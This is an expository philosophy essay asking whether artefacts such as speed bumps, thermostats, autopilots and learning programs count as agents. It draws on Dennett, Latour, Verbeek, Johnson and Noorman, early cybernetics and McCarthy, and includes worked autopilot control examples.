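# Whether artefacts and autonomous software are agents

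## What an autopilot does, and what calling it an agent could mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* opens by defining an agent, in general terms, as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. People are the obvious example, but pilots, engineers and ordinary speakers also use the language of agency for artefacts. They say that an autopilot "decides" to climb, a thermostat "wants" the room warmer, or a program "acted on its own". Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is literally true. Some consider it a convenient figure of speech, some think it is true of a few complicated machines, and some attribute a kind of agency to nearly everything people build.

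An artefact here is a material object or a program that people have made for a purpose. Kroes and Verbeek, in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), a collection of essays by philosophers of technology, define the term almost the same way but include only material things. Behaviour here means what a system does, without implying that the system intends or decides anything. In this sense, a sleeping person and a falling rock both behave.

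The autopilot is a good case to begin with, because its workings are public and simple enough to follow in full.

### How altitude hold works

Altitude hold is one of an autopilot's basic functions. The pilot flies to a height and presses a button, and the autopilot keeps the aircraft there. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US aviation regulator, divides the equipment into two parts. A computer called the flight director uses airspeed, altitude, heading and navigation data to calculate which control movements the aircraft needs. Electric motors called servos then move the control surfaces. The main surface for controlling altitude is the elevator, a hinged flap at the tail that tips the nose up or down.

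The process is a loop:

1. **Target.** When the pilot engages the mode, the system stores a reference altitude. On the equipment in Garmin's *Altitude Hold Mode (ALT)* (2026), a page from a cockpit manual, this is the aircraft's current altitude to the nearest 10 feet.
2. **Sensor.** A barometer measures the pressure of the outside air, which falls with height, and a computer converts the pressure into an altitude.
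3. **Error.** The system subtracts the measured altitude from the target.
4. **Correction.** A control law, the rule by which a controller turns a measured error into a correction, yields a command to the servos.
5. **Effect.** The elevator moves, the aircraft climbs or sinks, the pressure changes, and the barometer supplies a new reading.

Strictly speaking, the loop holds air pressure steady rather than height. *Altitude Hold Mode*, part of the documentation for the open-source drone autopilot ArduPilot, warns that when extreme weather changes the air pressure, the aircraft will follow the pressure and drift from its true altitude.

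*Flight Gear Autopilot* (Olson, 1998) describes an altitude hold that Curtis Olson wrote for the FlightGear flight simulator. Its control law is simple and has two layers. The outer layer sets a desired climb rate in proportion to the distance from the target altitude. The inner layer compares that rate with the actual climb rate and sets the elevator. The inner layer also has to add up past errors, because the elevator position needed for a given climb rate varies with weight, throttle and air density and isn't known in advance. The outer layer doesn't need to do this, because the right climb rate is zero once the altitude error is zero.

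An invented example, much simplified, shows the outer layer at work. Let the control law be

climb rate = *k* × (target altitude − actual altitude)

with *k* = 5 per minute, a target of 5,000 feet and an aircraft at 4,800 feet. The aircraft is 200 feet too low, so the first command is 5 × 200 = 1,000 feet per minute. If the aircraft takes up each commanded rate at once, the error after *t* minutes is 200 × e^(−5*t*), where e is the constant 2.718…, and every 12 seconds the error shrinks to about 37% of what it was.

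| Time | Error | Commanded climb rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 200 ft | 1,000 ft/min |
| 12 s | about 74 ft | about 368 ft/min |
| 24 s | about 27 ft | about 135 ft/min |
| 36 s | about 10 ft | about 50 ft/min |

A real aircraft takes time to change its climb rate, and real systems divide the work differently. On the Garmin equipment, a separate mode captures a newly selected altitude, and altitude hold takes over only within 50 feet of it. As in the example, though, the aircraft climbs quickly at first and then more slowly as it nears the selected altitude.

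### One episode, three descriptions

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out three strategies for predicting what a system will do, using a chess-playing computer as his example. Each strategy gives a way to describe the 36 seconds in the table.

The episode can be described in terms of physical causes alone. Air pressed on a capsule in the barometer and altered an electrical signal. The signal changed the state of some circuits, the circuits sent current to a motor, and the motor tilted the elevator. The airflow pushed the tail down, the nose came up, and the wings met the air at a steeper angle and lifted the aircraft. As the pressure on the capsule fell, the current fell too. This description includes no target or error, and the figure 5,000 is just the state of some memory cells. This kind of description fits a broken autopilot as well as a working one,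 and Dennett holds that anyone predicting a breakdown can do so only from this standpoint.

A functional description covers what the artefact is for and how its parts serve that purpose. The barometer is there to measure altitude, the control law to turn error into a climb rate, and the servo to move the elevator. Anyone who assumes each part does its job can predict the climb without knowing what the parts are made of. Purposes also provide a standard of correctness. A blocked pressure port is a fault only because the port is there to let air in.

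An intentional description attributes beliefs and goals to the autopilot. On this description, the autopilot climbed because it wanted to be at 5,000 feet, believed it was at 4,800, and believed that climbing would close the gap, and it eased off as it came to believe it was nearly there.

For these 36 seconds, this last description adds very little to the other two. Anyone who has the control law can work out that the aircraft will be about 74 feet low after 12 seconds, but from the belief and the desire they could predict only that it will climb. The belief and the desire also correspond closely to two stored numbers. ArduPilot's documentation lists an "Estimated ALT" and a "Target ALT", and in a case this simple "believes" and "wants" look like new names for them.

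Describing an autopilot in terms of beliefs and goals can also mislead. The FAA chapter warns about another mode, which holds a constant rate of climb. If the pilot commands a faster climb than the engine can sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings lose their lift. Someone who wanted to climb and knew the basics of flying would lower the nose. A defender of belief-and-goal talk can fairly answer that this autopilot has only one narrow desire, for a certain vertical speed, and no beliefs about stalls. But the defender is then adjusting the beliefs and desires to match the control law, and is really using the control law to predict what the aircraft will do.

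The intentional description looks most useful when an autopilot makes an error. ArduPilot's list of common problems includes a drone that drops a metre or two when it levels out after fast forward flight. A bubble of low pressure forms over the autopilot, which, in the manual's words, "leads the altitude hold controller to believe it is climbing", so the drone descends. The word "believe" conveys that the response was right for the altitude the controller had registered, but that the registered altitude was wrong. Yet a functional description can convey the same thing at slightly greater length, by saying that the barometer gave a false altitude and every later stage worked correctly on it.

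Dennett based his case on chess computers, which are more complex than an autopilot. The best ones in 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent's best hope was to ask which move would be most rational given the aims of chess. Intentional description was justified there because no other approach was manageable. Dennett added that his definition requires only that people can explain and predict such systems' behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, not that the systems really have any.

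Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher broadly on Dennett's side, wanted a stricter condition (Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*). He held that talk of beliefs and goals is legitimate only where it unites episodes that no single mechanism covers. An animal that gets food in many ways, prompted by various sights and smells, meets the condition, because "it wants food" picks out what those episodes share. A creature that waves its tentacles whenever it detects one particular chemical does not. Bennett thought the thermostat also fails the condition, and altitude hold as described above seems to fail it too, because the elevator moves whenever the pressure departs from the reference. He also insisted that the condition is a matter of degree and doesn't depend on whether something is an animal or an artefact, so more complicated machines could meet it.

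### Action and the standard account of agency

Whether the autopilot *acted* during its climb depends on what separates action from other behaviour. Most contemporary philosophers of action start from work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the resulting view into a conception and a theory. According to the conception, intentional action is primary and other action derives from it. If someone alerts a burglar by turning on a light, alerting the burglar is something they did, even though they didn't intend it, because they turned on the light intentionally. The conception also closely links acting intentionally to acting for a reason.

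The theory adds that behaviour is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right states, such as an intention, or a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it, make sense of the behaviour from the agent's own point of view. TheFThe phrase "in the right way" rules out cases like one of Davidson's. A climber intends to rid himself of the weight of a man on his rope by letting go, and the intention so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His intention caused exactly the movement he had in mind, but the loosening happened to him and was not an action.

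Below, "the standard account of agency" refers to two claims together: that an agent is something able to act intentionally, and that to act intentionally is to have intentions, or beliefs and desires, that cause the behaviour in the right way. On this account, behaviour counts as an agent's action because the agent intends it or intends something from which it follows. This causal theory has rivals, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action calls it possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action.

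In the autopilot, two stored numbers, a target and an estimate, caused the elevator to move. On the standard account, the climb was only behaviour unless those numbers amount to a desire and a belief, in which case it may have been an action.

### Three senses of "agent", and moral agency

People often call artefacts agents without making so strong a claim. In a chapter of the Kroes and Verbeek collection, Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman distinguish three senses of "agent".

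In the causal sense, an agent is something that makes a difference to what happens. A lock is an agent in this sense because it keeps out people who would otherwise walk in.

In the delegate sense, an agent is something that performs a task on behalf of someone else. Literary agents are a familiar human example, and some computer scientists use the word this way for programs that carry out online errands for a user.

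In the autonomy sense, an agent can think, decide and intend, and act accordingly. Johnson and Noorman connect this sense with the capacity to choose freely and for reasons, which is more than engineers usually mean when they call a machine autonomous.

The autonomy sense is close to the standard account but requires more. A cat that stalks a bird plausibly acts on a desire and a belief, which is enough for the standard account if cats have such states. But few people would say the cat chose freely in any sense that makes it responsible for what it did.

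The cat also shows that being an agent is different from being a moral agent. In another chapter of the same collection, Philip Brey gives three criteria for moral agency: the capacity for moral deliberation, being expected by others to keep to moral standards, and responsibility for what one does. A thing could satisfy the standard account of agency and fail all three. A program could therefore be an agent even if nobody could sensibly blame it for what it does.

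### Four cases and three questions

Four artefacts will serve as test cases for each account of agency.

A speed bump has no sensor or moving parts, but it changes how people drive. Kroes and Verbeek use it to illustrate a traditional view in ethics that only agents and their acts can be judged morally, and that calling a speed bump morally good is therefore a category mistake.

The refrigerator thermostat adds a sensor, a target and a switch. Johnson and Noorman remark that someone might call Johnson's refrigerator autonomous because it maintains its temperature "on its own". It does so only while she pays the electricity bill and the power company's staff do their jobs. The refrigerator is one component of a sociotechnical system, which consists of an artefact and the other artefacts, people and institutions it needs to work. The other three cases are also components of such systems, so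 anyone who calls one of them an agent has first singled out part of a larger system.

The autopilot has many sensors and modes, and it does work that a human pilot would otherwise do. The pilot still sets its targets and has to be ready to take over.

The last case is a program that learns. Johnson and Noorman mention software that learns its users' interests and habits and then looks for news on their behalf. Its programmers wrote the learning procedure, but the preferences it applies come from the user's data. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay on large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it), argues that people naturally describe such systems in mental terms, beginning with the phrase "machine learning", while they understand ordinary software by what its programmers designed it to do. That is a fair observation about how people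 talk, but the name of a field is weak evidence about what its products are like.

Disputes over these cases often confuse three questions. The first is whether the autopilot, or the learning program, has the states or powers that a given sense of "agent" requires. The second is what calling it an agent adds to a physical or functional description for someone who wants to predict the system, repair it or work alongside it. A driver who says that the navigation system "wants" her to turn left has said something useful but quite possibly false. A speed bump is an agent in the causal sense, but a traffic engineer learns nothing from hearing it. The third question is whether software is special, or whether a program that learns only has more of what the thermostat already has. Johnson and Noorman consider the claim that computational artefacts are autonomous in some distinctive way. Using the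 autopilot as their example, they conclude that it is not obvious that its agency differs from that of other artefacts.

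## Agency as making a difference and as acting for someone

A speed bump changes how people drive, and the town that installs it uses it to do a job that a police officer could do. The speed bump therefore has a fair claim to be an agent in both the causal sense and the delegate sense. Artefacts qualify easily because neither sense requires beliefs, intentions or even moving parts. It is harder to say whether calling them agents adds anything to calling them causes or tools.

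### The door closer

The best-known argument for counting ordinary objects as actors comes from the French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), he writes that sociologists look for social ties and moral rules strong enough to hold a society together, but never find enough of them. He compares them to physicists who can't find as much mass in the universe as their theories require. He argues that sociologists have counted only people and overlooked objects, which do much to regulate people's behaviour.

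Latour's main example is a door in Paris. A wall keeps out the cold but nobody can get through it, while a hole lets in both people and cold. A hinged door solves the problem as long as everyone shuts it, and many people don't. The managers could try to train every visitor, hire a porter (who might fall asleep or wander off), or fit an automatic door closer. Latour calls handing the work over to a person or a thing in this way "delegation".

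He also proposes measuring what a thing does by imagining what people or other things would have to do without it. Without the hinge, everyone entering the building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then brick it up again. Without the door closer, somebody would have to stand by the door all winter.

A door closer also imposes behaviour on its users, which Latour calls "prescription". A closer with a strong spring slams the door, so visitors have to learn to pass through quickly and keep their distance from one another. A hydraulic closer shuts the door gently, but it draws its energy from whoever pushes the door, so the door is too heavy for small children and frail adults.

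Latour describes a similar series of ways to slow cars, ending with the speed bump. He once slowed down for what looked like a man in a yellow suit waving a red flag, and realised as he passed that it was a machine. The road engineers could instead have used a flag alone, a sign, or a bump, which the French call a "policeman lying down". He thinks it is only a choice of style whether the thing that slows cars looks like a person, and he sees no reason to reserve the word "actor" for the human version.

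The thought experiment is a good way to find out how much work an artefact saves, but it doesn't measure agency. A river may protect a city that would otherwise need a wall and sentries. By Latour's test, the river does the work of sentries, although nobody delegated that work to it.

### The gun and its user

Latour goes further in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999). He argues that a person and a gun combine into a new agent whose goal may differ from the one the person began with. Someone who wanted only to injure an enemy may want to kill once he is holding a gun. Latour rejects both sides of the American gun-control debate because each treats either the person or the gun as fixed. Campaigners for gun control say that guns kill people, meaning that carrying a gun can turn a decent citizen into a criminal. The National Rifle Association answers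 that people kill people, and treats the gun as a neutral tool that only makes killing quicker.

Latour uses the word "actant" for anything that takes part in an action, human or not, and he holds that the action belongs to the whole association of actants. For example, he attributes flying to the US Air Force rather than to its B-52s.

Latour's claim that a weapon changes what its holder wants is plausible, but it is empirical, and he supports it with a vignette. Even if it is true, the new desire is the person's. The gun helped to cause it, as a few drinks might have done, and nothing in the story requires a third agent made up of man and gun. His other claim, that action belongs to the whole association, is more persuasive for the Air Force than for the gunman, but an air force contains many people who plan and give orders, while the gunman is the only planner in his case.

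### Verbeek's joint agency

Peter-Paul Verbeek gives a more careful version of the idea of joint agency in his chapter of *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, which he co-edited. He holds that technologies mediate between people and the world, meaning that they shape what people perceive and do.

Verbeek's central example is ultrasound in pregnancy. A scan presents the fetus through measurements that bear on its health, such as the thickness of the fold at the nape of the neck. This makes the unborn child a possible patient, and parents may have to make a decision about a disability they would once have seen as fate. Declining the scan has become a decision too. The machine doesn't force anyone to have an abortion, but the parents wouldn't face the same choice without it. Verbeek concludes that agency is spread across people and things, and that this kind of agency could not exist without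 both.

Verbeek complains that critics misread him as saying that things are agents. He says it is hard to find a scholar who seriously believes that technologies are agents in the way people are. Those who speak of the moral agency of things, himself included, want to revise the concept of agency. On the revised concept, neither a speed bump nor a person has moral agency alone. He also distances himself from Latour, who describes people and things in the same terms. He wants to keep the distinction between them and give up only the idea that they are separate.

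The complaint is about half fair. In another chapter of the collection, Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers quote work from 2008 in which Verbeek called it plausible to attribute a form of intentionality to artefacts, although one that depends on human intentionality. Verbeek's own chapter still argues that technologies belong in "the realm of intentionality", because the Latin *intendere* means to give direction. But the etymology doesn't show that a crash barrier intends anything when it gives direction to cars.

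Verbeek also answers an objection from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who points out that a mountain shapes what climbers do and decide, yet it would be absurd to credit the mountain with intentions. An artefact differs from the mountain, according to Peterson, because people designed it for a purpose, but this gives it only an intentional history and not intentions. Verbeek replies that technologies have influence beyond what anyone intended, since nobody developed ultrasound to change how people decide about abortion. That is a good reason not to reduce an artefact's influence to its designer's plans, but it does not distinguish the artefact from the mountain, whose influence on climbers nobody intended at all.

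Illies and Meijers object that if a man and his pistol together are the moral agent, then the pair should be blameworthy, yet nobody punishes the pistol. Verbeek answers that a thing can have a part in an action without being open to blame. This is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. If only the person deliberates and can be blamed, the pistol's share of the agency looks like a causal contribution, which is roughly how Johnson and Noorman read Verbeek's account.

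Verbeek also draws attention to a kind of causal contribution that is easy to miss. A speed bump acts on a driver who already knows what she wants, whereas the learning program that picks a reader's news affects which events the reader hears about, before there is any decision for it to influence.

### Whether everything becomes an agent

If making a difference is enough for agency, then mountains, potholes and fog are agents too. Proponents of actor-network theory, the approach associated with Latour, more or less accept this, since they refuse to sort people, natural things and artefacts into kinds before an investigation begins. That rule is sensible for a researcher who might otherwise overlook the door closer. But as an account of agency, it makes "agent" mean little more than "cause", so the autopilot is an agent only in the sense that the wings are.

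*From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) describes a narrower account of agency by Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson. They hold that an agent must have causal effects and intentionality but need not have a mind. In their sense, a thing has intentionality if its function directs it at something outside itself. A telephone is directed at fingers, ears and speech, and a speed bump is directed at cars. On this account the speed bump is an agent, but a pothole that slows cars isn't, because nobody made it for that purpose.

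This distinction depends on people's plans, as an invented case shows. Suppose a council discovers that a pothole outside a school is slowing the traffic and decides to leave it unfilled for that reason. The pothole now has a purpose, and Powers and Johnson would presumably have to consider whether it has become an agent, although only the council's plans have changed. It seems right that a thing's function can depend on what people want from it, but odd that the council's decision could make the pothole capable of acting.

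Brey objects that the bump's directedness comes from the designers and traffic controllers who intend cars to slow down, and that the bump has no intention of its own. Even without that objection, the narrower account wouldn't distinguish the four test cases, because the bump, the thermostat, the autopilot and the learning program all have functions and effects, as does the refrigerator's door handle.

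### Influence without agency

The opposite extreme is the view that artefacts are neutral. Joseph Pitt defends a version of this view in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", in the same collection. His value neutrality thesis is that artefacts do not have or contain values. For Pitt, a value motivates people to bring about a state of affairs they prefer, and it makes little sense to speak of an artefact's motives.

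Pitt challenges a story the political theorist Langdon Winner tells about Robert Moses, who oversaw the building of roads and parks around New York. According to Winner, Moses wanted overpasses on Long Island too low for buses, so that poorer city residents couldn't reach the beaches. Pitt notes that other scholars dispute the history, but his main argument doesn't depend on their being right. He asks where anyone could find Moses's values in the drawings. They give the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing in them marks the height as an expression of prejudice. He adds that so many people make so many decisions about any artefact that nobody could single out the value it is supposed to embody.

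Neither a failure to find values in an artefact's drawings nor the number of values behind it shows that the artefact embodies none. Nobody can find a banknote's purchasing power by examining the paper, but the banknote still buys things. Pitt may be right that values belong only to people, but a bus still can't get under an overpass that is too low. Pitt also concedes that people rarely kill with their bare hands, and that humans with guns do the killing. Calling the gun "neutral" doesn't describe what it contributes to the killing, and some description of that is still needed.

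Brey proposes the term "moral factor" for any person or thing that helps to determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. A factor is positive or negative relative to some moral principle, and it is intentional or accidental. For the principle that people should drive safely, a speed bump and a traffic controller are both positive intentional factors. A pothole that happens to slow the traffic is an accidental one. An impostor in police uniform who waves drivers into danger is a negative intentional factor. The terms also cover the council's pothole, which changes from an accidental factor to an intentional one.

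Brey judges a concept by what it brings out and what it hides. He grants that calling artefacts moral agents brings out their influence on conduct, which ethics has tended to neglect. But it hides the fact that people act for reasons and can respond to them. Residents can argue with a police officer whose decision they object to, but to get rid of a speed bump they have to persuade the council or dig it up. This difference seems a good reason to keep separate words for people and artefacts. Brey's other worry, that a wider use of "agent" would damage the moral image of human beings, is less convincing, since chemists' talk of bleaching agents hasn't made people think less of human beings.

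"Moral factor" is as broad a term as "cause", though, and it says nothing about how the bump gets a driver to slow down.

### An action scheme for the speed bump

Illies and Meijers offer a more detailed tool, the action scheme, which they define as the repertoire of possible actions available to a person or group in a given situation, each with a certain degree of attractiveness. Three kinds of context shape it. For a driver, the physical context includes the road and the car, the social context includes traffic rules and the price of repairs, and the intentional context includes what the driver believes, wants and feels.

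Their example is a paediatrician driving to a night shift. She is worried about arriving late, she has just quarrelled with her husband, and she knows how much the car means to him. The table gives each of her options an invented attractiveness score from 0 to 10.

| Option | No bump | Bump | Bump, and she is angry enough to want the car damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast to arrive on time | 8 | 2 | 2 |
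| Drive slowly and arrive late | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Drive fast over the bump to damage the car | not available | 0 | 9 |

The bump makes fast driving less attractive than slow driving, because a damaged car could make her very late. It doesn't make slow driving itself more attractive. It also gives her a new way to damage the car. Most drivers would have no interest in that option, but for this driver, on a bad enough night, it could be the most attractive one. The bump is the same in the last two columns, but the driver's state differs. The scores don't determine what she will do, because Illies and Meijers treat attractiveness as only making a choice more likely and leave the choice, and the responsibility for it, with her.

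*A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* describes the same effect in different terms, saying that the bump "translates" a driver's goal from protecting students into protecting the car's suspension. The action scheme also captures this change, with the advantage of showing when it won't happen. A driver who cares about the students will slow down with or without the bump, and one who wants to wreck the car may speed up.

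Illies and Meijers also use action schemes against Verbeek's argument that artefacts are in some way autonomous because nobody can fully predict their effects. Energy-saving light bulbs were meant to cut electricity use, but they also made it cheap to leave the lights on, and many people left them on for longer. The designers had overlooked how the bulbs would change other people's options, which explains the result without supposing that the bulbs are autonomous. Laws have unforeseen effects for similar reasons. Illies and Meijers conclude that designers have a "second-order responsibility" for how their products change what other people can do and are inclined to do, while users remain responsible for what they choose.

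An action scheme, however, needs a person with a choice to make. It can show what a pilot gains when altitude hold leaves her free to study a chart, but not what the autopilot is doing meanwhile. When a refrigerator's thermostat switches on the compressor at night, nobody is choosing anything, and it is more natural to say that the thermostat is doing a job for the household.

### Delegating a task and delegating responsibility

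The delegate sense of "agent" comes from law and business, where an agent is someone with authority to negotiate for a client, or "principal". In *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (2008), Johnson and Powers compared software to such agents to explore whether some form of responsibility could apply to computer systems. A surrogate agent pursues someone else's interests in that person's place, as a tax accountant does.

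Comparing tax software to an accountant is attractive because the standard for a surrogate's work comes from the job and the client. An accountant who claims the wrong deduction fails the client whatever he was thinking, and tax software that makes the same mistake fails the client in much the same way, whether or not it has a mind. But an accountant who finds something odd in the figures can also advise against filing the return, or refuse to work on it. Johnson and Noorman use the same comparison to warn that calling both "agents" can hide differences between them.

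Responsibility is the most important difference to them. People usually hand over responsibility along with a task when they delegate to other people, but they hand over only the task when they delegate to artefacts.

Their argument rests on what a human delegate can do. A writer may authorise a literary agent to find a publisher and negotiate preliminary terms for a book. The writer can't specify every move in advance, so the agent has to use judgement, based on her experience and her understanding of what the writer wants. The two can renegotiate the goals as they go. Because the agent has this latitude, the writer can ask her to explain her decisions and praise or blame her for them.

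Johnson and Noorman say that an artefact follows well-defined rules, and that people allow its behaviour to vary only where they don't care about the variation. Nobody minds if a clock's hands are a few milliseconds fast or slow. If the hands run backwards, people say that the clock is malfunctioning, not that it is irresponsible, and if they blame anyone, they blame its makers. A traffic light and a police officer can both direct cars at a junction, but they differ morally. An officer who waves a lorry into the path of a cyclist has to answer for it, whereas if a light shows green in both directions, investigators look for a person who designed, installed or maintained it badly.

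This distinction works well for clocks and traffic lights, but less well for Johnson and Noorman's own example of the news-finding program, because the user cares a great deal which articles the program picks and nobody wrote a rule for each choice. Assistants built on language models now also accept loosely worded instructions and change course when the user objects, so the distinction can no longer depend only on a lack of latitude.

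A better argument for holding people responsible for a program's work starts from what responsibility involves. The literary agent can recognise that she has let a client down, owe the client something for it, and lose her reputation or her living. A program may produce a fluent explanation of why it chose an article, but that alone doesn't make it capable of any of these things. Until a program is capable of them, people have to be responsible for its work, even if it is hard to say which people when nobody could have predicted the choice.

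### Metaphor, analogy or a wider use of the word

Johnson and Noorman regard talk of artefacts "acting for" someone as a metaphor. They think the metaphor is useful because it quickly conveys what a complicated program is meant to do for its user, but they warn that it can also lead people to assume more similarity than there is.

This seems right about part of what the phrase means but too cautious about the rest. In its plainest use, a thing does a job for a person if the person wants the job done and has put the thing in place to do it. A dishwasher literally washes the dishes for its owner. People have applied words for human work to machines before; a "computer" was once a person employed to do calculations. Calling a door closer a delegate in this plain sense is a legitimate extension of the word.

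Acting on someone's behalf, as a literary agent does, involves more than making a difference. It includes having authority, using judgement and answering to the client. A door closer does none of these, so calling it an agent in this sense is a metaphor. An analogy is safer because it states the point of comparison. A traffic light stands to the highway authority roughly as an officer directing traffic stands to the police force, so drivers have to stop for either, but this doesn't imply that the light can be negligent.

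The traffic light also shows that one part of the richer relation can exist without the others. A red light binds drivers as firmly as an officer's raised hand does, because the law gives the signal that force. The light therefore has a kind of authority, although it cannot exercise judgement or be held accountable.

In the plain sense, all four test cases do jobs for someone. The bump slows cars for the town, the thermostat keeps food cold for the household, the autopilot holds altitude for the pilot, and the program finds news for the reader. A mountain or an ordinary pothole doesn't qualify, because nobody gave it a job. The delegate sense is therefore narrower than the causal sense and more informative. It still doesn't distinguish a learning program from a paperweight, which holds down papers for its owner.

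The idea of acting for someone is useful in practice because it raises the question of whom an artefact works for. Latour's door-closer keeps the building warm for the people who run it, but makes the door harder to use for anyone carrying packages. A phone that reports a child's whereabouts works for the parents, and the child may not welcome it. Johnson and Noorman describe the news program as working for its user, but the company behind such a program may have designed it to keep people reading for as long as possible. A literary agent who secretly favoured the publisher would be betraying her client, whereas if the program favours the company, any betrayal is by the company and not the program.

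## From goal-directed behaviour to beliefs and goals

A paperweight and an autopilot both do jobs for their owners, but only the autopilot measures how far it is from where it should be and acts to reduce that distance. Many writers take this as a reason to say that some machines have goals. A few add that these machines also have beliefs, which would bring them close to satisfying the standard account of agency.

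### Feedback and purpose

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the modern discussion to a wartime attempt by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote a short paper about machines and living things in general.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, look only at an object's inputs and outputs and ignore what is inside it. They classify its behaviour by asking four questions:

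1. Does the object supply the energy for its output? If so, the behaviour is active. The flight of a thrown stone is passive.
2. Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed at a goal? If so, it is purposeful. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event.
3. Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is going on? If so, it is feedback behaviour. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but too fast to correct on the way.
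4. Does the object respond to where its goal is going to be? An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is heading.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" denies that all machines behave purposefully. A roulette wheel is deliberately designed to have no goal. A clock has a purpose, but its hands don't move toward any final position. A gun serves its user's purposes, but the user can also fire it at random. By contrast, the paper calls machines such as target-seeking torpedoes "intrinsically purposeful".

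The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which an object's distance from its goal controls what it does next. Negative feedback can also go wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose an altitude hold makes its corrections in separate steps, and that each step removes a multiple *g* of the error:

next error = (1 − *g*) × present error

With *g* = 0.5, an aircraft that starts 200 feet too low will be 100 feet too low after one step, then 50, then 25. With *g* = 2.5, every correction overshoots, so the aircraft goes from 200 feet too low to 300 feet too high, then 450 too low, then 675 too high.

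Rosenblueth and his co-authors saw the same growing swings in patients with disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient tries to bring a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. This counts in favour of their approach, because they reached a hypothesis about the brain by describing patients and machines in the same terms.

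Their scheme also separates the four test cases better than the causal and delegate senses of "agent" do. The speed bump is passive, since the car supplies all the energy. The altitude hold is active, purposeful and controlled by feedback, but with the simple control law it isn't predictive, because it responds only to the present error. The refrigerator is classified the same way. Its thermostat alone is harder to classify, because it only switches a current that comes from elsewhere, and the 1943 paper counts an object as passive if it merely controls outside energy, as a soaring bird does. The news program has feedback if the reader's clicks change what it picks next.

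### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper in 1950, and the October issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed his comments, a reply and his rejoinder. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener list among his targets their definition of behaviour, their use of the word "correlation" and their claim that a system can reach a final condition. They add that he seems to object to nearly everything they wrote.

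Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Whatever an object does, it ends up in some condition, and an observer could call that condition its goal. For example, a battery-powered toy car crosses the floor and stops against a wall. It supplies its own energy and ends in a definite spatial relation to another object, so perhaps its goal was to reach the wall. The 1943 paper can exclude this case because it requires a goal-seeking object to receive signals from its goal at some time, and the toy car receives none from the wall.

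A machine that has feedback but never reaches its goal is more of a problem. The overshooting altitude hold never settles at any height, so an observer who sees only its behaviour may not be able to tell which height is its goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls this the problem of failure and illustrates it with the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also that of catching a bird.

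The obvious repair is to ask what the cat would have done. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it and kept chasing it past obstacles. Tugby argues that the most straightforward ways of making this precise either face counterexamples or become empty. An engineer can avoid this problem with an altitude hold, though not with a cat, by reading the target from the device's memory. But this means giving up on identifying goals from outside the system.

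Rosenblueth and Wiener answered Taylor with the example of a car pursuing a man along a road to run him down. In a passage quoted in *The Things We Do*, a book that explains feedback control, they asked what important difference it makes to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a mechanism is steering. They also denied that a machine's goal has to be the one its designer had in mind. According to Tugby, they pointed out that a weapon's organisation could direct it at innocent victims even though its designer did not intend this.

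Who or what is steering makes little difference to the man on the road if he plans to jump aside, but it matters a great deal if he plans to shout that he isn't the person the driver is looking for. A driver who believes she is chasing her enemy may stop when she finds out that she isn't.

Taylor's rejoinder proposed that purpose depends on what the agent wants and believes. He also noted that the rival view was more than thirty years old, and that Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed it in 1917, using thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry had provisionally defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation. On that definition, a torpedo without expectations has no purpose, however well it steers.

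Taylor used "belief" broadly, though. He was willing to say that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if the man had never thought about it. This makes it harder to exclude machines, since whatever justifies attributing this unconscious belief to the man might also be true of a machine.

### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy accepted that conclusion and said that even thermostats have beliefs. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) distinguishes between legitimate and useful ascriptions. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. McCarthy thinks ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but of little use, because anyone can understand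 a thermostat without doing so. He admits that he raised the example partly to provoke.

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting and off when it is a degree warmer. He ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. It has no opinion about the weather or about who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. McCarthy doesn't claim that it understands the concept "too cold" either; those words belong to the language of the person describing the thermostat.

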